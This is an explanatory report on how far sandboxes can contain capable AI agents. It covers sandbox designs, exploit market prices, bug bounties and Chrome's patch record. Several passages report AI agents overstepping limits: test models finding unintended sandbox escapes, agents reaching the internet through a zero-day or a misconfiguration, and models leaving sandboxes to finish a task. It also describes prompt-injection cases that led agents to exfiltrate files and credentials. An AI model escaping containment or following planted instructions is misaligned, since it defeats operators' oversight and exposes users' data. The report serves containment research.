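# What the price and frequency of sandbox escapes imply for containing capable AI agents

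## Sandboxes, escapes and why an AI agent is a special case

A sandbox is an environment that lets a program run while limiting what it can reach on the rest of the machine. The machine and operating system that the sandbox runs on are called the host. Web browsers use sandboxes to contain code from web pages, and cloud companies use them to keep customers who share a computer from reaching one another's data. More recently, developers have begun to run AI agents in them. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by running commands, writing code and calling other software, often without a person approving each step. An escape happens when a program inside the sandbox gains access to something the sandbox's operator meant to keep out of reach.

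Sandbox developers do not usually promise that escape is impossible. The developers of gVisor (2019), an open-source sandbox that began at Google, assumed that an attacker with enough time and resources could break any boundary, and tried to make the attempt as slow and expensive as they could. On that view, the strength of a sandbox depends on how much money, time and skill an escape takes, and how often someone finds a way to escape.

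### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's own code the program inside can reach. The most important part of that code is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and the network. A program uses these through system calls, which are requests to the kernel such as "open this file". gVisor's *Security Model* defines the attack surface as all the interactions that a malicious program can have with the rest of the system. An exploit is working code that turns a flaw into access, and *Security Model* states that the most common form uses flaws that can be reached through system calls.

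The browser process sandbox shares the most with the host. A browser runs a web page's code in a separate process with very few permissions, and the host's kernel enforces the restrictions. When the page needs a file or a network connection, its process must send a request to a more privileged part of the browser. Code in the process can therefore attack the host's kernel, through the system calls the restrictions still allow, or the privileged part of the browser that handles the requests. An attacker who starts from a web page usually needs a chain of at least two exploits, one to take over the page's process and one to escape the sandbox.

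Some AI coding tools use the same kind of sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes the one around Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It uses restriction features of macOS and Linux, lets the agent write only to its project folder and blocks the network by default. According to gVisor's developers, filters on system calls protect well only when they allow exactly what one program needs, and a filter loose enough for most programs leaves most of the kernel exposed. Browser makers can write a narrow filter because they know what a page's process needs, but it is hard to write one in advance for a coding agent, which may install and run almost anything.

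In a container, programs share the host's kernel but see their own files, processes and network. The kernel enforces this separation, but both it and the software that starts and manages containers remain exposed to attack. Developers adopted containers largely because they make software easy to package and move, and containing hostile code was a secondary purpose. gVisor's developers, who offer an alternative, write that "Containers are not a sandbox", since a single flaw in the shared kernel can allow an escape. (Under the broader definition used here, a container is a sandbox, though a weak one.) *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that catalogued more than 200 weaknesses across the software layers of container systems. It also notes that large cloud providers typically run agents behind stronger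 isolation, while much of the open-source agent software and the tooling on developers' own machines relies on ordinary containers.

gVisor is itself the best-known userspace kernel: a program that plays the part of the kernel for whatever runs inside the sandbox, while the host treats it as an ordinary application. When the sandboxed program makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and answers from its own code. If the program asks for its own process number, for instance, gVisor looks the number up in a table it keeps, and the host's kernel takes no part. Some requests do need the host, such as reading a real file. For those gVisor makes calls of its own from a short permitted list, and never passes the program's call straight through. An attacker would have to defeat both gVisor's kernel and the host's, which share no code. What stays exposed is gVisor's own code, the short list of host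 calls, and a helper process that handles files. The processor stays exposed too, because gVisor offers little protection against side channels, in which a program infers secrets from the behaviour of the hardware.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by a hypervisor, a program that manages virtual machines using special processor features. Lecture notes from Rutgers University explain that an attacker who takes over even the kernel inside a virtual machine is still confined to that machine, but can attack its neighbours over the network, much like an attacker on a compromised physical machine in the same organisation. The hypervisor and the software that imitates disks, network cards and other devices also remain exposed to attack. One page of gVisor's documentation calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation", while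 its *Security Model* warns that device code can be more complex than a simple system call and that the supporting programs on the host frequently run without any sandbox of their own. Both can be right if a virtual machine has few points of contact with the host but the code handling them is complicated.

Virtual machines also have drawbacks. They use more memory, start more slowly, and can hide their contents from the people responsible for the host's security. When Anthropic put its office agent, Claude Cowork, in a virtual machine, corporate customers asked why their security software could no longer monitor activity inside it. At the time of writing, Anthropic's remedy was to let administrators fetch event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

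A microVM is a virtual machine stripped of most devices so that less code can be attacked. The hypervisor and the processor enforce the boundary, as in a full virtual machine, but an attacker can still target the hypervisor, the few devices left and the part of the host's kernel that supports them. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* (2026) reports that Firecracker, a microVM system developed by Amazon's cloud division, starts in under 125 milliseconds, adds less than 5 mebibytes of memory and can launch up to 150 microVMs a second on one host. That speed removes much of the old reason for using a container without a virtual machine. Docker, which is best known for containers, now offers a product that runs each coding-agent session in its own microVM.

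### Misconfigurations, known flaws and zero-days

A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a way out of a sandbox even though the software has no flaw. For example, an operator may give a container administrative powers over the host or leave a network connection open. Such mistakes are easy to make in developer tools, improvised test set-ups and fast-moving prototypes, according to *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026), a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) of its work with Marchand and colleagues. While AISI's researchers were building their escape tests, SandboxEscapeBench, models found four unintended ways out.

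A known flaw has been disclosed or fixed but may still be present on a given host. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) gives the example of a 2024 flaw in runc, a program that many container systems use to start containers. The flaw allowed an escape to the host's files and has since been fixed. Whether it still matters on a particular host depends on the patch gap, the time between a flaw becoming known and that host receiving the fix. Operators have some control over this gap, but none over a zero-day, a flaw for which the software's maker has no fix yet.

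Cloud Native Now compares two cases from 2026 in which AI agents reached, for different reasons, systems that their operators believed were out of bounds. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill reached the internet through a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw, in an internal server that supplied them with software packages. The flaw was in this supporting service, not in the container itself. Anthropic's models reached real systems through a misconfiguration, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left internet access switched on.

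The distinction matters for any estimate of how hard it is to escape a sandbox. Somebody has to discover a zero-day or buy one, and the prices can be high. Other people have already discovered the known flaws, and exploiting a misconfiguration may only require noticing it. Since an agent needs only the easiest way out, the price of a zero-day is a guide to the strength of a correctly configured, up-to-date sandbox, but a poor guide to the strength of any other.

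Even a secure sandbox can leak data through the connections it allows. Anthropic reports that an outsider's hidden instructions led Claude Cowork to send a user's files to the outsider's account through a network destination the product was allowed to contact. The virtual machine had worked as designed. Anthropic writes that the hypervisor and gVisor have been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was a network filter the company had built itself.

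### What changes when the program inside is an agent

Most browser attackers have to get their own code running before they can try to escape the sandbox, so the sandbox is a second line of defence. An agent faces no such first line, because its operator lets it run code and it would be of little use otherwise. Marchand and colleagues therefore assume that the agent already has access to the inside of the sandbox. Cloud companies have long been in a similar position, since they rent computing power to strangers who can run whatever they like, and gVisor and Firecracker exist largely for that reason. Isolation is already the main defence against such tenants. The argument that agents break the assumptions behind sandboxes therefore applies more strongly to containers and process sandboxes on a developer's laptop than to the isolation used in public clouds.

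Another difference is that ordinary malicious software generally follows a plan its author made beforehand, while an agent can examine the files, programs and settings around it, form a guess, test it and revise it. If one approach fails, the agent may look for another, and users value this persistence when it is fixing a bug.

An AI agent can also try many times. If each escape attempt has an independent one per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Marchand and colleagues put many of their test runs at around one dollar each, so a hundred such runs would cost only about $100. Real attempts are rarely independent, though. If the sandbox has no flaw that the agent can find, every attempt will fail. Anthropic's figures for a related problem, outsiders hijacking an agent with planted instructions, also show success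 rising with repetition. Attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 per cent of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures. If those 100 attempts had been independent, each with a 0.1 per cent chance, the second figure would have been about 9.5 per cent.

Anthropic sorts the risks from an agent by origin: a user who directs it to do harm, deliberately or through carelessness; an outside attacker who reaches it through the files, tools or network it uses; and the agent itself, taking a harmful action that nobody requested. These categories can overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code malicious instructions that looked routine. In 25 repetitions, the agent sent the employee's stored credentials to an outside address 24 times. It had no hostile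 goal and, as far as it could tell, was helping its user. Anthropic has also seen its models leave a sandbox "helpfully", to finish a task. A sandbox therefore has to contain agents that are trying to help as well as hostile ones.

Whether a model can escape is therefore a separate question from whether it will try. Training and instructions affect whether it tries, while a sandbox limits what it can do if it does. Rashidi points out that an attacker who has hijacked a model gains nothing if the surrounding system blocks the action. According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

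### What the security agencies advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of the kind described above. Formal guidance will replace it. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency wants agents to run in a sandbox at all times, and warns that they could discover and exploit weak settings or flaws in the controls around them. It recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that the settings are what the operator thinks they are. Its scale for separating computing work runs from no isolation, where an agent shares a machine with other work, to dedicated hardware. For especially risky activity, the agency considers a disconnected environment, with tools and information loaded beforehand,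 the most robust choice.

Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, concludes that one layer of sandboxing is not enough for high-stakes work. A container alone provides only one layer between the agent and the host's kernel. The NCSC is also unwilling to rely on the model's good behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that built-in safeguards can be bypassed or prove insufficient where the risk is higher. The Australian Signals Directorate took the same position in November 2026 in *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests of hacking ability, where developers may have deliberately switched the safeguards off.

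The NCSC also wants operators to keep protected logs of what an agent does and to be able to halt it at once. This suggests a defence that does not depend on the sandbox holding. An operator who notices an escape can stop the agent and begin restoration, which means replacing any system that may be compromised with a copy known to be clean. How much this helps depends on the dwell time, which is how long an intruder is in a system before somebody detects it.

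### The kinds of evidence

Public evidence on the strength of sandboxes comes from people with different purposes. Software makers pay bug bounties, which are rewards for reported flaws, while exploit brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. Their prices could indicate what an escape is worth to a buyer and, less directly, what it costs a skilled person to produce one, but not what it costs an AI agent, whose labour may be far cheaper.

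Public records of flaws show how often escapes from a given kind of sandbox are disclosed and how long fixes take. They omit flaws that nobody has found or disclosed, and the count may rise only because more people are looking. Controlled tests measure capability under conditions that the researchers know exactly, but if the agent is instructed to escape, the test can't show whether it would have tried unprompted.

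An incident report can show that an agent escaped during real work, what kind of failure allowed it, and how long the operators took to notice. Calculating an escape rate also requires the operator to publish how many runs passed without an escape. Most evidence on detection and restoration comes from intrusions by human attackers, and it applies to agents only to the extent that they move at a similar speed and leave similar traces.

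## What escape exploits sell for and what they cost to make

Writers on the exploit market quote four kinds of figure as "the price" of an exploit. The most reliable is a documented sale, confirmed by a court record, a leaked contract or an official statement. Bug bounties come next. The software maker confirms that the flaw is real and often publishes the amount, but it sets the rate without bidding against other buyers. Contest prizes are also real payments, made for exploits that worked in a timed public demonstration, but the organisers fix the sums in advance and pay less when a second team attacks the same product. The least reliable figures are the offers exploit brokers advertise. These are the most a broker says it might pay, and outsiders rarely learn whether any seller received that amount.

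*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation of about 150 price records, uses a similar ranking. It puts court-confirmed sales in the first of eight tiers and brokers' price lists in the sixth, and excludes bounties. It is useful for older deals but contains mistakes, such as misdating the sentencing in the best-documented recent case by four months, so the figures below that rest on it alone deserve less trust. It also warns of a bias that better checking would not remove. Sales tend to become public when somebody leaks documents, sues or goes to prison, so the deals that stayed secret are missing.

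### Who sells what

A researcher with a working escape can report it to the software's maker for payment or sell it to a broker. The maker fixes the flaw, and the exploit then stops working on any machine that receives the update. A broker pays the researcher to keep the flaw secret, because the exploit loses most of its value once the maker learns of it. Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, sells to police and intelligence agencies. Operation Zero, in St Petersburg, sells to the Russian government and other customers outside NATO. Some companies, such as Trenchant, employ their own researchers and need no broker. Trenchant is a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris and sells hacking tools to the United States and its closest intelligence allies.

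The terms of sale also vary, and they can affect the price. Some buyers want exclusive rights, while others let the seller sell the same exploit again. In 2024, a seller on a criminal forum advertised an exploit against a network security product for about $30,000, or about $60,000 with exclusive rights. Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose internal emails leaked in 2015, bought three non-exclusive exploits against Flash, a browser plug-in, for between $39,000 and $45,000 each, paid in monthly instalments. According to the compilation, one US agency offered the researcher Charlie Miller $80,000 for a Linux exploit if it worked on a particular version of the system, and he eventually sold it without that condition for $50,000.

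Middlemen also take a share. In 2012, a developer sold an iPhone exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000, and the intermediary kept 15 per cent, leaving the developer $212,500. Two exploits equally hard to write can therefore sell for quite different amounts.

### The Williams case

In the best-documented recent sale, Peter Williams, an Australian who became Trenchant's general manager, stole eight exploit components from the company between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to Operation Zero under a false name. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a federal judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner the same day and, according to MeriTalk, named the firm as the buyer of the eight tools.

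Accounts of the case give three very different sums: $1.3 million, $4 million and $35 million. Justice Department documents and court filings show why they differ. The contracts could have paid $4 million in total, and Williams received $1.3 million for the exploits he delivered, according to *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia).

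The difference comes largely from the way Operation Zero paid. According to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, which draws on the court filings, the contracts generally promised a first payment once the broker confirmed that the code worked, and further payments if it kept working. In one contract, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. He could earn more by supplying a version that still worked if the maker of the target software fixed the flaw.

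Three of the eight contract prices are public. Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports $240,000 plus additional payments for the first tool in 2022, $2 million for another in late 2023, and $500,000 for the last in June 2025. The broker was to pay $300,000 of that last sum at once and the rest in two instalments, ending in September. FBI agents confronted Williams in August, so his exposure cut off at least some of the money. No public document shows how much of the missing $2.7 million was for payments that his arrest prevented, exploits that had stopped working, or support that he never gave. The filings also describe the $1.3 million as upfront payments, so he may have collected more.

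The $35 million figure is an estimate of value and losses, not a price anyone paid. Williams told FBI agents that two of the eight tools, listed in the filings as Items 1 and 3, were worth about that much, which Zetter Zero Day takes to mean revenue that Trenchant may have lost. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* records his admission that he had cost the company $35 million. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer* reports that prosecutors asked for repayment of that amount, but in May 2026 the judge ordered him to pay $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million. The company's evidence about its losses is under seal, so outsiders can't check either figure.

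An exploit's sale price can be far below its value to a business. Operation Zero's initial price for Item 1 was $240,000, while Williams valued Item 1 and one other tool at $35 million to Trenchant. A company can license the same tool to several governments over years and provide support, whereas Williams was selling stolen goods under a pseudonym and could hardly have sued a buyer who stopped paying. Prosecutors say he chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest rates on the open market, so a poor choice of broker probably doesn't explain the low price.

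Dividing the totals by eight gives $162,500 received, or $500,000 promised, per component. These averages are useful for understanding the exploit trade, but they can't be treated as the price of a sandbox escape, because the targets of the eight tools are not public and may have been phones, browsers or something else. Trenchant dismissed another employee whom it suspected of leaking exploits for Chrome, Google's browser, but no public filing states that Williams sold any. Trenchant also sold its products both whole and in parts, so a "component" may be only one part of an exploit chain.

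### Bounties and contest prizes

Google's bounties are much more informative about browser escapes because the target is public. Kovacs's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* describes CVE-2025-4609, a flaw that a researcher using the name Micky reported on 22 April 2025. Google issued a fix in mid-May. Micky's exploit escaped Chrome's sandbox and ran a program on the machine in 70 to 80 per cent of attempts. Google paid $250,000, its maximum for an escape. The largest single reward in any of its bounty programmes the year before was $110,000.

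Most of that reward was for the working exploit rather than for the discovery. The early 2025 version of Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* set out four levels for a sandbox escape:

- up to $25,000 for a basic report showing that the flaw existed and that an attacker could reach it;
- up to $35,000 for a high-quality report that demonstrated memory corruption;
- up to $90,000 for a demonstration that the attacker could control what the program wrote to memory;
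- up to $250,000 for an exploit that ran the attacker's own code.

A proven exploit could earn ten times as much as a basic report of the same flaw. The standard reward dropped to only $5,000 to $10,000 if the escape depended on a couple of ordinary clicks by the user or on a race condition, where the exploit works only if operations inside the machine happen with the right timing.

The amounts above were for escapes by an attacker who already controlled the process that runs the web page. Researchers who also showed how to take over that process could earn up to $55,000 more, for a maximum of $305,000 for the whole attack. An AI agent already runs code inside its sandbox, so the $250,000 for the escape alone is the closer comparison.

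SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* reports that Google paid $250,000 rewards for complete Chrome escapes. Few researchers earn that much. More than 700 people shared $17.1 million, an average of at most about $24,000 each, and Chrome accounted for over $3.7 million of the total.

Google runs separate programmes for the layers beneath a container or a virtual machine. kernelCTF pays for exploits against the Linux kernel, and kvmCTF pays for attacks on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. When Google launched kvmCTF in 2024, the top reward was also $250,000, for a complete escape from a virtual machine. Those launch terms predate Google's 2026 changes to its other bounties.

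Contest results cover more kinds of software. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists the first-day results of a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, which paid $523,000 that day for 24 previously unknown flaws. The largest prize, $175,000, went to a researcher who combined four flaws to escape the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser. Another researcher won $50,000 by exploiting a single flaw in NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors and is common on machines that run AI models. A second team also attacked the toolkit but could not get its exploit to work in the time allowed.

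Prizes for kernel-level exploits were smaller. A privilege escalation exploit that gave an ordinary user of Red Hat's Linux full control of the machine earned $20,000. The equivalent on Windows 11 earned $30,000 for the first team and $15,000 for each of the next two. The organisers pay less for repeat wins, so the later exploits were not necessarily easier to write. Privilege escalation does not always allow a sandbox escape, because the sandbox may block access to the vulnerable part of the system.

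They also pay less for a flaw that somebody else has already reported. One team earned $40,000 for a new flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while another earned $10,000 for one the company already knew about. A successful attack on Anthropic's Claude Code, which also used a flaw its maker already knew about, earned $20,000. These attacks may not have been sandbox escapes, but the payments now give outside researchers a financial reason to study the software around an agent.

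Contest prizes for virtual machine escapes are harder to find. The compilation lists a $200,000 prize for an escape from VMware's ESXi, a widely used hypervisor, at China's Tianfu Cup in 2019. That price is old, and the buyer's interests were different. Exploits from the contest could reach Chinese state agencies, and according to the compilation, somebody later used a prize-winning iPhone exploit from the 2018 event against Uyghurs.

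### What brokers advertise, and what they pay

Brokers advertise much larger sums. In its 2024 price list, the latest in the compilation, Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for Chrome exploits, up to $3.5 million for exploits of Apple's Safari browser, and $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits. Operation Zero offered $200,000 to $20 million for some phone exploits in September 2023. By August 2025, its owner had cut the headline price for a chain of phone exploits to $2.5 million, according to the compilation.

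Zerodium, the first broker to publish a price chart, is mainly of historical interest. In 2015 it offered $50,000 for privilege escalation on an operating system and $80,000 for a browser attack that included a sandbox escape. By 2019 it advertised $500,000 for a Chrome exploit. If the two browser entries describe comparable exploits, the advertised price rose by about 58 per cent a year. The compilation cites a 2022 study by Dellago, Simpson and Woods, which found that brokers' published maximums rose by an average of about 44 per cent a year.

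None of these lists, as reproduced in the compilation, gives a price for escaping a container or a virtual machine. Brokers' customers mostly want to read people's phones, and the lists reflect that demand. The lack of a listed price for container escapes doesn't show that they are easy or that nobody buys them privately.

The table brings together the figures for exploits whose targets are public. It omits the Williams sales for that reason.

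| Target | Date | Kind of price | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser: Chrome escape | 2025 | Bounty paid | $250,000 | Kovacs |
| Browser: Edge escape | May 2026 | Contest prize | $175,000 | Childs |
| Browser: Edge attack with escape | 2019 | Contest prize | $55,000 | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| Browser: Chrome | 2024 | Broker's offer | Up to $3,000,000 | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
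| Browser: Chrome | 2019 | Broker's offer | $500,000 | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| Browser: attack with escape | 2015 | Broker's offer | $80,000 | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| Container: NVIDIA Container Toolkit | May 2026 | Contest prize | $50,000 | Childs |
| Operating system: Windows privilege escalation | 2014 | Documented sale | $95,000 | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |
| Operating system: Windows 11 privilege escalation | May 2026 | Contest prize | $15,000 to $30,000 | Childs |
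| Operating system: Red Hat Linux privilege escalation | May 2026 | Contest prize | $20,000 | Childs |
| Virtual machine: VMware ESXi escape | 2019 | Contest prize | $200,000 | *Confirmed Historical Prices* |

The only documented sale in the table is more than a decade old. Hacking Team bought that Windows exploit for $95,000, about 63 per cent of the $150,000 the seller had asked. It also bought an Adobe Reader exploit for $80,500, about 80 per cent of the listed price of $100,000.

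The gap between what brokers advertise and what they pay could be much wider. The compilation lists no matched offers and payments to test its claim that brokers usually pay 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised maximum. It also finds a more than hundredfold gap between Operation Zero's $20 million headline offer and the average of $162,500 that Williams received per component. That comparison is weak because the offer was for a complete attack on a phone, while Williams sold components for unknown targets and his exposure interrupted the payments.

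According to court filings, the $2 million contract Williams signed for one of his tools in December 2023 was consistent with an offer that Operation Zero had advertised that September. An advertised price can therefore be a fair guide to what a broker will agree to pay. Across all eight contracts, though, Williams received about a third of what the broker had promised, a shortfall that advertised prices don't reflect.

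Zerodium's budget is another reason for caution. According to the compilation, Zerodium spent $1 million to $3 million a month on exploits in 2019, when it was advertising $2 million or more for phone attacks. At those prices, a month's budget would have bought at most one.

### What it costs to make one

Prices are only indirect evidence of cost. A researcher who fails usually earns nothing, so the rewards for success have to cover the cost of failures. If one project in three ends in a $250,000 reward, a researcher living on bounties breaks even at an average cost of about $83,000 per project. Someone who works for the challenge or the reputation might spend far more, and a salaried team at a government contractor may not count the cost this way.

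Direct accounts of the work are rare. One of the most detailed is *Journey to Root, Episode I*, the security company Calif's account of attacking Chrome in 2026. Calif reports that three researchers, working part-time, took about three months to find five flaws, join them into a chain and make it reliable. They used Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex for most of the work and collected $117,000 in bounties from Google.

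The team found the first flaw in early March and the others about a month later. By early May it had a complete chain on Windows, but it failed too often. A few more weeks of intermittent work brought the chain's success rate close to 100 per cent. The researcher who found the flaws had almost no previous experience with browsers. Calif estimates that a leading offensive security firm would once have needed six months to a year to do the same task, with people working roughly full-time.

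Calif does not give a cost for this work, but a rough estimate is possible. If "part-time" means half-time, three people over three months put in 4.5 person-months. At an assumed $20,000 per person-month, their labour would have cost $90,000, somewhat less than the bounties brought in. Calif's older benchmark is six to twelve months of work, which would have cost $360,000 to $720,000 for a full-time team of the same size. On these assumptions, AI cut the labour by a factor of four to eight. This result depends heavily on the assumed hours and team size, and it leaves out the price of the AI models. The benchmark is also Calif's judgement, not a measurement.

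There are two other reasons not to treat $90,000 as the price of an escape. First, the chain ends in Chrome's GPU process, which handles graphics. That process has more privileges than the one that runs a web page, but on Windows it is still restricted, so an attacker would need another step to gain general access to the host. Google's early 2025 rules offered up to $85,000 for taking over such a process and up to $250,000 for a full escape, which suggests the missing step is a large one. Second, Calif's project succeeded, and companies seldom publish accounts of three-month projects that fail, so the figure may leave out the cost of unsuccessful attempts.

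Nor did the models do the work alone. Calif's researchers credit their own choice of what to show the models as the decisive factor in finding the flaws, and they checked the candidates by hand. At one stage Claude tried many approaches to a problem without success, then solved it at once after a hint of a few words. The models were better at long, repetitive tuning, which they did with very little guidance. The project shows how much cheaper AI can make a capable human team, but it can't show what an agent would spend on an escape without one. (Later tests measure that more directly.)

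The cost of finding a flaw has fallen further than the cost of building an exploit. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test on a serious flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. In the first round, the best model then available ran for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding the flaw. Eight months later, a model found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells automated tools for finding flaws, so it has an interest in the result. A flaw in V8 mainly helps an attacker take over the page's process, and an escape would still need more flaws and a working exploit to join them.

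### Whether AI is lowering prices

The case that AI has already lowered prices rests mainly on Google's bounties. In April 2026, Google cut its standard Chrome rewards. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* puts the new base reward for a memory-safety flaw at $500, before multipliers for how easily an attacker could reach and exploit it. Researchers noted that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their former level. After a surge of AI-assisted submissions, Google also phased out bonuses it introduced in 2025 for stronger demonstrations. For Android, it stopped rewarding most reports about parts of the Linux kernel it doesn't maintain, unless the researcher proves the flaw is exploitable on Android or one of Google's devices.

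The same announcement also contains the best counterevidence. Google cut what it pays for things that AI now produces in bulk, but kept or raised what it pays for rare, working attacks. It still pays up to $250,000 for a complete Chrome exploit chain, and it raised the top reward for a lasting attack on the security chip in its Pixel phones that requires no action by the user from $1 million to $1.5 million. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as expecting its total payments to rise in 2026, even though a single report may earn less.

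In March, Google complained about reports of invented or trivial bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). In the autumn, it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its products through its open-source bounty programme. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes the decision to invalid, AI-generated reports that overwhelmed the reviewers. If most of the reports were worthless, the pause shows that AI has made bad reports easy to produce, but not that it has made good exploits cheap to develop.

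In *Google stopped paying for tails*, Martin (2026), who writes for Xint, thinks that invalid reports are only part of the problem. Martin points out that Google stopped paying for reports but kept paying for fixes, and that demanding better proof had not solved the problem for Google or for the code-hosting company GitHub. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026. Most of the junk reports stopped after that, but valid reports began to arrive at twice the previous year's rate, nearly all produced with AI help. At HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others, submissions rose by about 76 per cent in the year to March, and the backlog of confirmed but unfixed flaws grew 21-fold.

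On this evidence, the price of a reported flaw is falling because makers are receiving more reports than they can handle. The price of a working escape covers much more labour, and public figures don't show it falling comparably. A month after Google's cuts, the Edge escape at Pwn2Own still earned $175,000. That is weak evidence of a stable market, since contest organisers set prizes in advance and have reasons to keep them attractive. Google's $250,000 is also weak evidence, because it is a maximum that the company could leave unchanged even if the cost of earning it fell sharply.

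AI could raise or lower private prices for exploits. Cheaper labour should increase the supply. But Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the company is also using AI to find and fix hundreds of flaws. Each fix may disable an exploit that somebody has already bought. Calif's researchers expect that a flaw one person finds with AI is increasingly likely to be known to others. On the first day of Pwn2Own, three successful entries relied on flaws that were no longer new. Buyers have less reason to pay for exclusive rights to an exploit if others may soon find the same flaw, though an exploit that looks likely to keep working could become more valuable.

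Companies that build exploits have not settled where the offensive market is heading. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), written for the New York security firm Margin Research, calls the market's future one of the most hotly debated topics in the field. Public sales records are little help because they lag so far behind the technology. Williams signed his last contract with Operation Zero in June 2025, about nine months before Calif's team found the first flaw in its exploit chain.

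## The public record of browser sandbox escapes

Google fixed more security flaws in two Chrome releases in the summer of 2026 than in the previous 23 releases combined, and many of the serious ones could in principle help an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. Google was still offering up to $250,000 for a working escape. Both can be true because Chrome's public record lists flaws, and attackers are known to have turned very few of them into exploits.

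### How Google records a flaw

Google announces each Chrome release in an advisory with one line per flaw. Each line gives the flaw's CVE number (a standard identifier used across the security industry), its severity rating, the kind of flaw, the part of the browser it was in, who reported it and when, and any reward paid. Chrome 151, for example, came out in late July 2026 with 370 fixes. Its advisory lists CVE-2026-17673, an integer overflow (a calculation whose result is too large for the space the program allows) in the network protocol QUIC, which Google itself reported on 16 May.

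That line doesn't mention the sandbox. According to the fuller CVE record, reproduced by the security company Rapid7 (2026), the flaw allowed an attacker "who had compromised the renderer process to potentially perform a sandbox escape". The advisories don't identify sandbox escapes, so anyone counting them has to go through the CVE records.

The renderer is the sandboxed process that runs a web page's code. An attacker who "had compromised the renderer process" already controls it, usually by exploiting another flaw, so a flaw that requires this is only the later part of an exploit chain. The requirement gives ordinary web users some protection. It would give much less against an AI agent, which can run code inside its sandbox from the start. But coding agents don't usually run inside Chrome's renderer, and many of these flaws are in privileged parts of Chrome that an agent's sandbox doesn't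 include, so the number of Chrome escapes isn't a count of the ways an agent could escape.

The word "potentially" also matters because Google can list and fix a flaw before anyone has shown that an attacker could exploit it. Turning flaws into a reliable exploit chain can then take weeks more work, as it did for Calif's team.

Outsiders usually can't judge how hard a listed flaw would be to exploit, because Google may withhold the details until most users have the fix. Severity scores don't help much. ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2026-12726-1* (2026), a notice from the makers of a Linux system, reproduces the records for many of the Chrome 151 flaws. Two have almost identical descriptions, but one scores 8.3 out of 10 and the other 9.6. Both are use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has released, and both require a compromised renderer.

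### How many flaws, and how many escapes

According to Google, Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major releases combined. The average rose from fewer than 47 fixes per release to 536. The rise had begun a little earlier. Security Boulevard's *Google Patches 429 Chrome Vulnerabilities in Major Browser Update* (2026) reports 127 fixes in Chrome 148 on 5 May and another 151 in an update on 27 May.

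Chrome 149 fixed 429 flaws, a record for one release at the time. Google found 371 of them itself, according to an article reposted on longform.social. SecurityWeek's *Chrome 149 Patches 429 Vulnerabilities* gives roughly the same split, with outside researchers reporting 3 of the 22 critical flaws, 10 of about 90 high-severity ones and about 40 of the rest.

These totals depend on what is counted. The launch advisories for Chrome 149 and 150 list 429 and 433 fixes, 862 in total. The other 210 presumably came in smaller updates, such as one in June that fixed 74 flaws, according to VPNCentral's *Chrome 149 Update Fixes 429 Security Issues*. The count for a single release can also vary. For Chrome 150, Malwarebytes' *Chrome needs another whopper update to fix 382 security bugs* (2026) gave 382 on 1 July, while a copy of Google's advisory in a French university's archive gives 433.

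By the end of July, Google had fixed more than 1,800 Chrome flaws in 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. Eight later updates fixed 1,708 more, bringing the year's total above 3,500. *21 critical vulnerabilities in the latest Chrome update* (Arntz, 2026) reported on 2 December that the latest of these updates fixed 229 flaws.

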